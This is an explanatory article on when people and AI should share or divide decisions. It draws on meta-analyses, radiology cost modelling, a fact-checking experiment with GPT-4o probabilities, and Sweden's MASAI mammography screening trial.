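One reason to divide cases between people and AI is that when they share every case, they tend to do worse than whichever of the two is better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this by pooling 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), enough to move an average person to about the 74th percentile.

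| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

The gain for creating content could be due to chance, but the difference between creating content and making decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that someone who writes with AI can supply the ideas and leave the routine text to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

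Whether the person or the AI is better to begin with matters even more. The meta-analysis describes experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people with AI advice will do worse than the AI alone on more and more tasks as AI improves.

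The comparison is slightly harsh, because the winner is picked after the results are known, so any luck counts in its favor. The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. Results were 0.34 standard deviations better with such feedback, but the uncertainty interval just includes zero, and no study had assigned feedback at random.

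Newer AI does not appear to have closed the gap. There was reason to hope it would, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (plus or minus 0.17). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone.

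That last figure helps explain why reports of AI at work sound more positive than this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports positive findings in about 86% of 140 evaluations, but those evaluations compared people who had AI with people who didn't.

Only three of the original 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those three, people and AI together did better than either alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the interval around this estimate extends well below zero, so they may have done worse. In the newer studies, dividing the work was associated with better results (p = 0.03), though the studies that did so may differ from the others in many ways.

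### Who should read which X-ray

Agarwal and colleagues used the data from their radiology experiment to work out the best division for chest X-rays. The AI scores every X-ray first. For each possible score, the hospital then chooses whether the AI decides alone, a radiologist reads the X-ray without seeing the score, or a radiologist reads it with the score. It picks the option with the lowest total of

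cost of a missed finding × expected errors + cost of the radiologist's time

False alarms also count as errors, with about half the weight of a missed finding. The radiologist's time costs $10 per patient with or without the AI, and the AI itself costs nothing.

Suppose that at one particular score the three options have the error rates below, counted in missed findings. The numbers are invented.

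| Who decides | Errors per 100 patients | Cost per patient if a missed finding costs $1,000 | Cost per patient if it costs $5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 3.0 | $30 | $150 |
| Radiologist alone | 2.5 | $35 | $135 |
| Radiologist with AI | 2.7 | $37 | $145 |

The radiologist is more accurate than the AI here, but if each error costs $1,000, her extra accuracy saves only $5 per patient, which is less than her time costs. If each error costs $5,000, it saves $25 per patient, which is more than her time costs, so she should read the X-ray.

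In the real data on cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. However high that cost is, radiologists should decide at most 51% of cases, and they should decide most of those without seeing the AI's score. When the AI was confident that nothing was there, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When it was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI, but they did worse if they saw its score. The most accurate division makes fewer errors than radiologists working alone and saves $4.90 of the $10 per patient.

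This result depends on the mistakes radiologists make when they combine the AI's evidence with their own. There would be no reason to hide the AI's score from a radiologist who followed Bayes' rule. If a missed finding cost $10,000, she would read 79% of the X-rays, all with the AI's help, and the AI alone would read the other 21%, on which she would have agreed with it anyway. Training that corrected radiologists' mistakes would therefore change the best division of cases as well as improve their readings.

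Agarwal and colleagues analyzed one finding at a time. A real X-ray might need a radiologist to check for a fracture even when the AI rates the lungs as almost certainly clear, and once she has the image open, leaving the lungs to the AI saves little time. They also calculated the division from readings in which radiologists saw every kind of case. Nobody has tested how radiologists would read if they received only the cases that were hard for the AI.

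### Finding the best division from one curve

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal and colleagues developed a method that allows for such changes without an experiment on every possible arrangement. It requires data on how often the AI gives each probability, and a curve, V(x), showing the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing an AI probability of x. The probabilities must be calibrated, so that 70% of the statements the AI rates at 70% are true.

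Suppose the AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true. If it decides alone, it will call the statement true and be right 95% of the time. If people who see the 95% are right only 90% of the time, then V(0.95) is 0.90 and the AI should decide. For a statement rated at 55%, the AI alone would be right 55% of the time. If people who see that rating are right 68% of the time, the people should decide.

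The curve also shows that it is better to give people the exact probability. In the fact-checking experiment, people were right about 64% of the time when they saw 57%, and 79% of the time when they saw 81%. With equal numbers of both kinds of statement, they would average 71.5%. If the system instead showed the average probability, 69%, for every statement, people would be right only about 69% of the time.

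The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. It doesn't matter whether their mistakes come from overconfidence, distrust of the AI or lack of effort, because V(x) already includes their effects.

### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 US adults to judge 30 statements each from a database based on Wikipedia. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They did better than the AI alone when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range.

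The researchers used these results to predict how well other arrangements would work. In September they tested the predictions on about 2,000 new participants. GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People decide without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People always see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
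| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements was 1.6 points more accurate than using the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than showing people its probability every time. It also cut the time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's probability for their share of the statements added only 0.2 points of accuracy, which could be due to chance.

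The predictions were close, though people without AI did better than expected, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people. People's accuracy therefore depended on more than the number they saw.

A statistical formula that combined each person's answer with the AI's probability was right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than dividing the statements between people and the AI. Combining answers may help more in medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and AI made different mistakes. But this method requires a person to diagnose every case, so it saves no time.

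The fact-checking and radiology results both support giving people the cases on which the AI is unsure. Showing people the AI's probability for those cases made radiologists less accurate and barely helped fact-checkers. The fact-checkers' main mistake, unlike the radiologists', was overconfidence. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting neglect of the AI.

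The researchers also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, given web access. On its own, the model was right 86.4% of the time. People should still decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. If people saw the AI's probability and decided every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to one from GPT-4o. The model may be more accurate than 86.4%, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

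### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden's screening programme normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the MASAI trial, which compared this with a system in which a predictive AI's score, from 1 to 10, determined the number of radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

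*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the system found more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, those that screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is about 82 cancers compared with 93. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully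 worse, but the 12% reduction could be due to chance.

By these figures, screening detected about 80% of cancers with the AI and 74% without it. Screening with the AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European experts take as a sign of real benefit.

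MASAI is good evidence that an AI can safely decide where a second radiologist is needed. A low score might have made a single reader less careful, as seemed to happen to the screening readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment when the AI missed a cancer, but there was no sign of more missed cancers overall. We can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from dividing the work and how much from the AI's marks, because the radiologists had both.

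MASAI also didn't test leaving any mammogram to the AI alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the version of the AI used in MASAI to past Norwegian mammograms. The AI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If it had cleared everything below that score without a radiologist, it would have missed the other 13%. A newer version would have missed 6.5%. Automating only the lowest scores would miss fewer cancers but save less work. England is starting a larger trial at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

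### What automation gives up

An AI that reads only the image can be confident in an assessment that the patient's history would overturn. In the radiology experiment, access to clinical history improved radiologists' accuracy. If hospitals divided cases by the AI's score alone, they would treat a patient with an alarming history like anyone else with the same score. They could reduce this risk by sending certain patients to a radiologist whatever the AI's score.

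Law and regulation may also rule out automation. Most approved medical AI supports a doctor's decision, and if an AI clears a patient alone, responsibility for a mistake is less clear. If a person must make every decision, fact-checkers should instead see the AI's probability every time, since they were right 72.3% of the time with it and 68.9% without it. Radiologists should see the AI's score mainly when the AI is confident that a finding is absent. Sweden's approach is another possible compromise, because it saves a lot of work while keeping a radiologist responsible for every patient.

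People pay less attention when the AI seems sure. Fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds. Automating the cases where the AI is confident avoids paying people to check answers they look at less closely. But if nobody looks at those cases, nobody will notice when the AI gets worse, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner. Sending a random sample to people would help catch this and keep radiologists in practice with ordinary cases.

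Automation also changes the cases that people see. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the AI clears 600 patients, 12 of whom have it. Of the 400 left for the radiologist, 138 have the disease, or about 35% instead of 15%. If she still expects 15%, she may dismiss signs she should take seriously. The fact-checking experiment dealt with this by telling people what share of the statements they received were true, and their accuracy was close to the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their radiology analysis leaves out such changes, so its 51% figure is less certain than the fact-checking results.

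### Does this apply to generative AI?

Agarwal and colleagues warn that their main conclusion, that radiologists should work next to AI rather than with it, may not hold for generative AI. The problem is the type of output more than the model, since GPT-4o worked well in the fact-checking experiment when it gave a probability. A draft report or treatment plan has no single probability of being right, so a hospital can't easily decide which drafts to send out unchecked. Alex Moehring, a co-author of both studies, told Krass that generative AI has no natural equivalent of the Bayesian benchmark for judging how well people use its advice.

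The shortfall seems to carry over to generative AI, since people using it in the 2026 pooled results still did worse than the better of the two alone. But the remedy of giving whole cases to one or the other may not carry over. With generative AI, it may make more sense to divide each case into parts, so that a doctor examines the patient and decides on treatment while the AI drafts the letter. Agarwal and colleagues point out that even in radiology, an AI that can replace a radiologist on one diagnosis may still complement her in the job as a whole.

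In one experiment, Alibaba divided whole customer-service chats between workers and a generative AI agent, with mixed results. The company assigned chats to the agent by type of problem rather than by how likely the agent was to succeed, and workers had to step in on most of the agent's chats. The division might have worked better if Alibaba had reliably estimated which chats the agent could handle.
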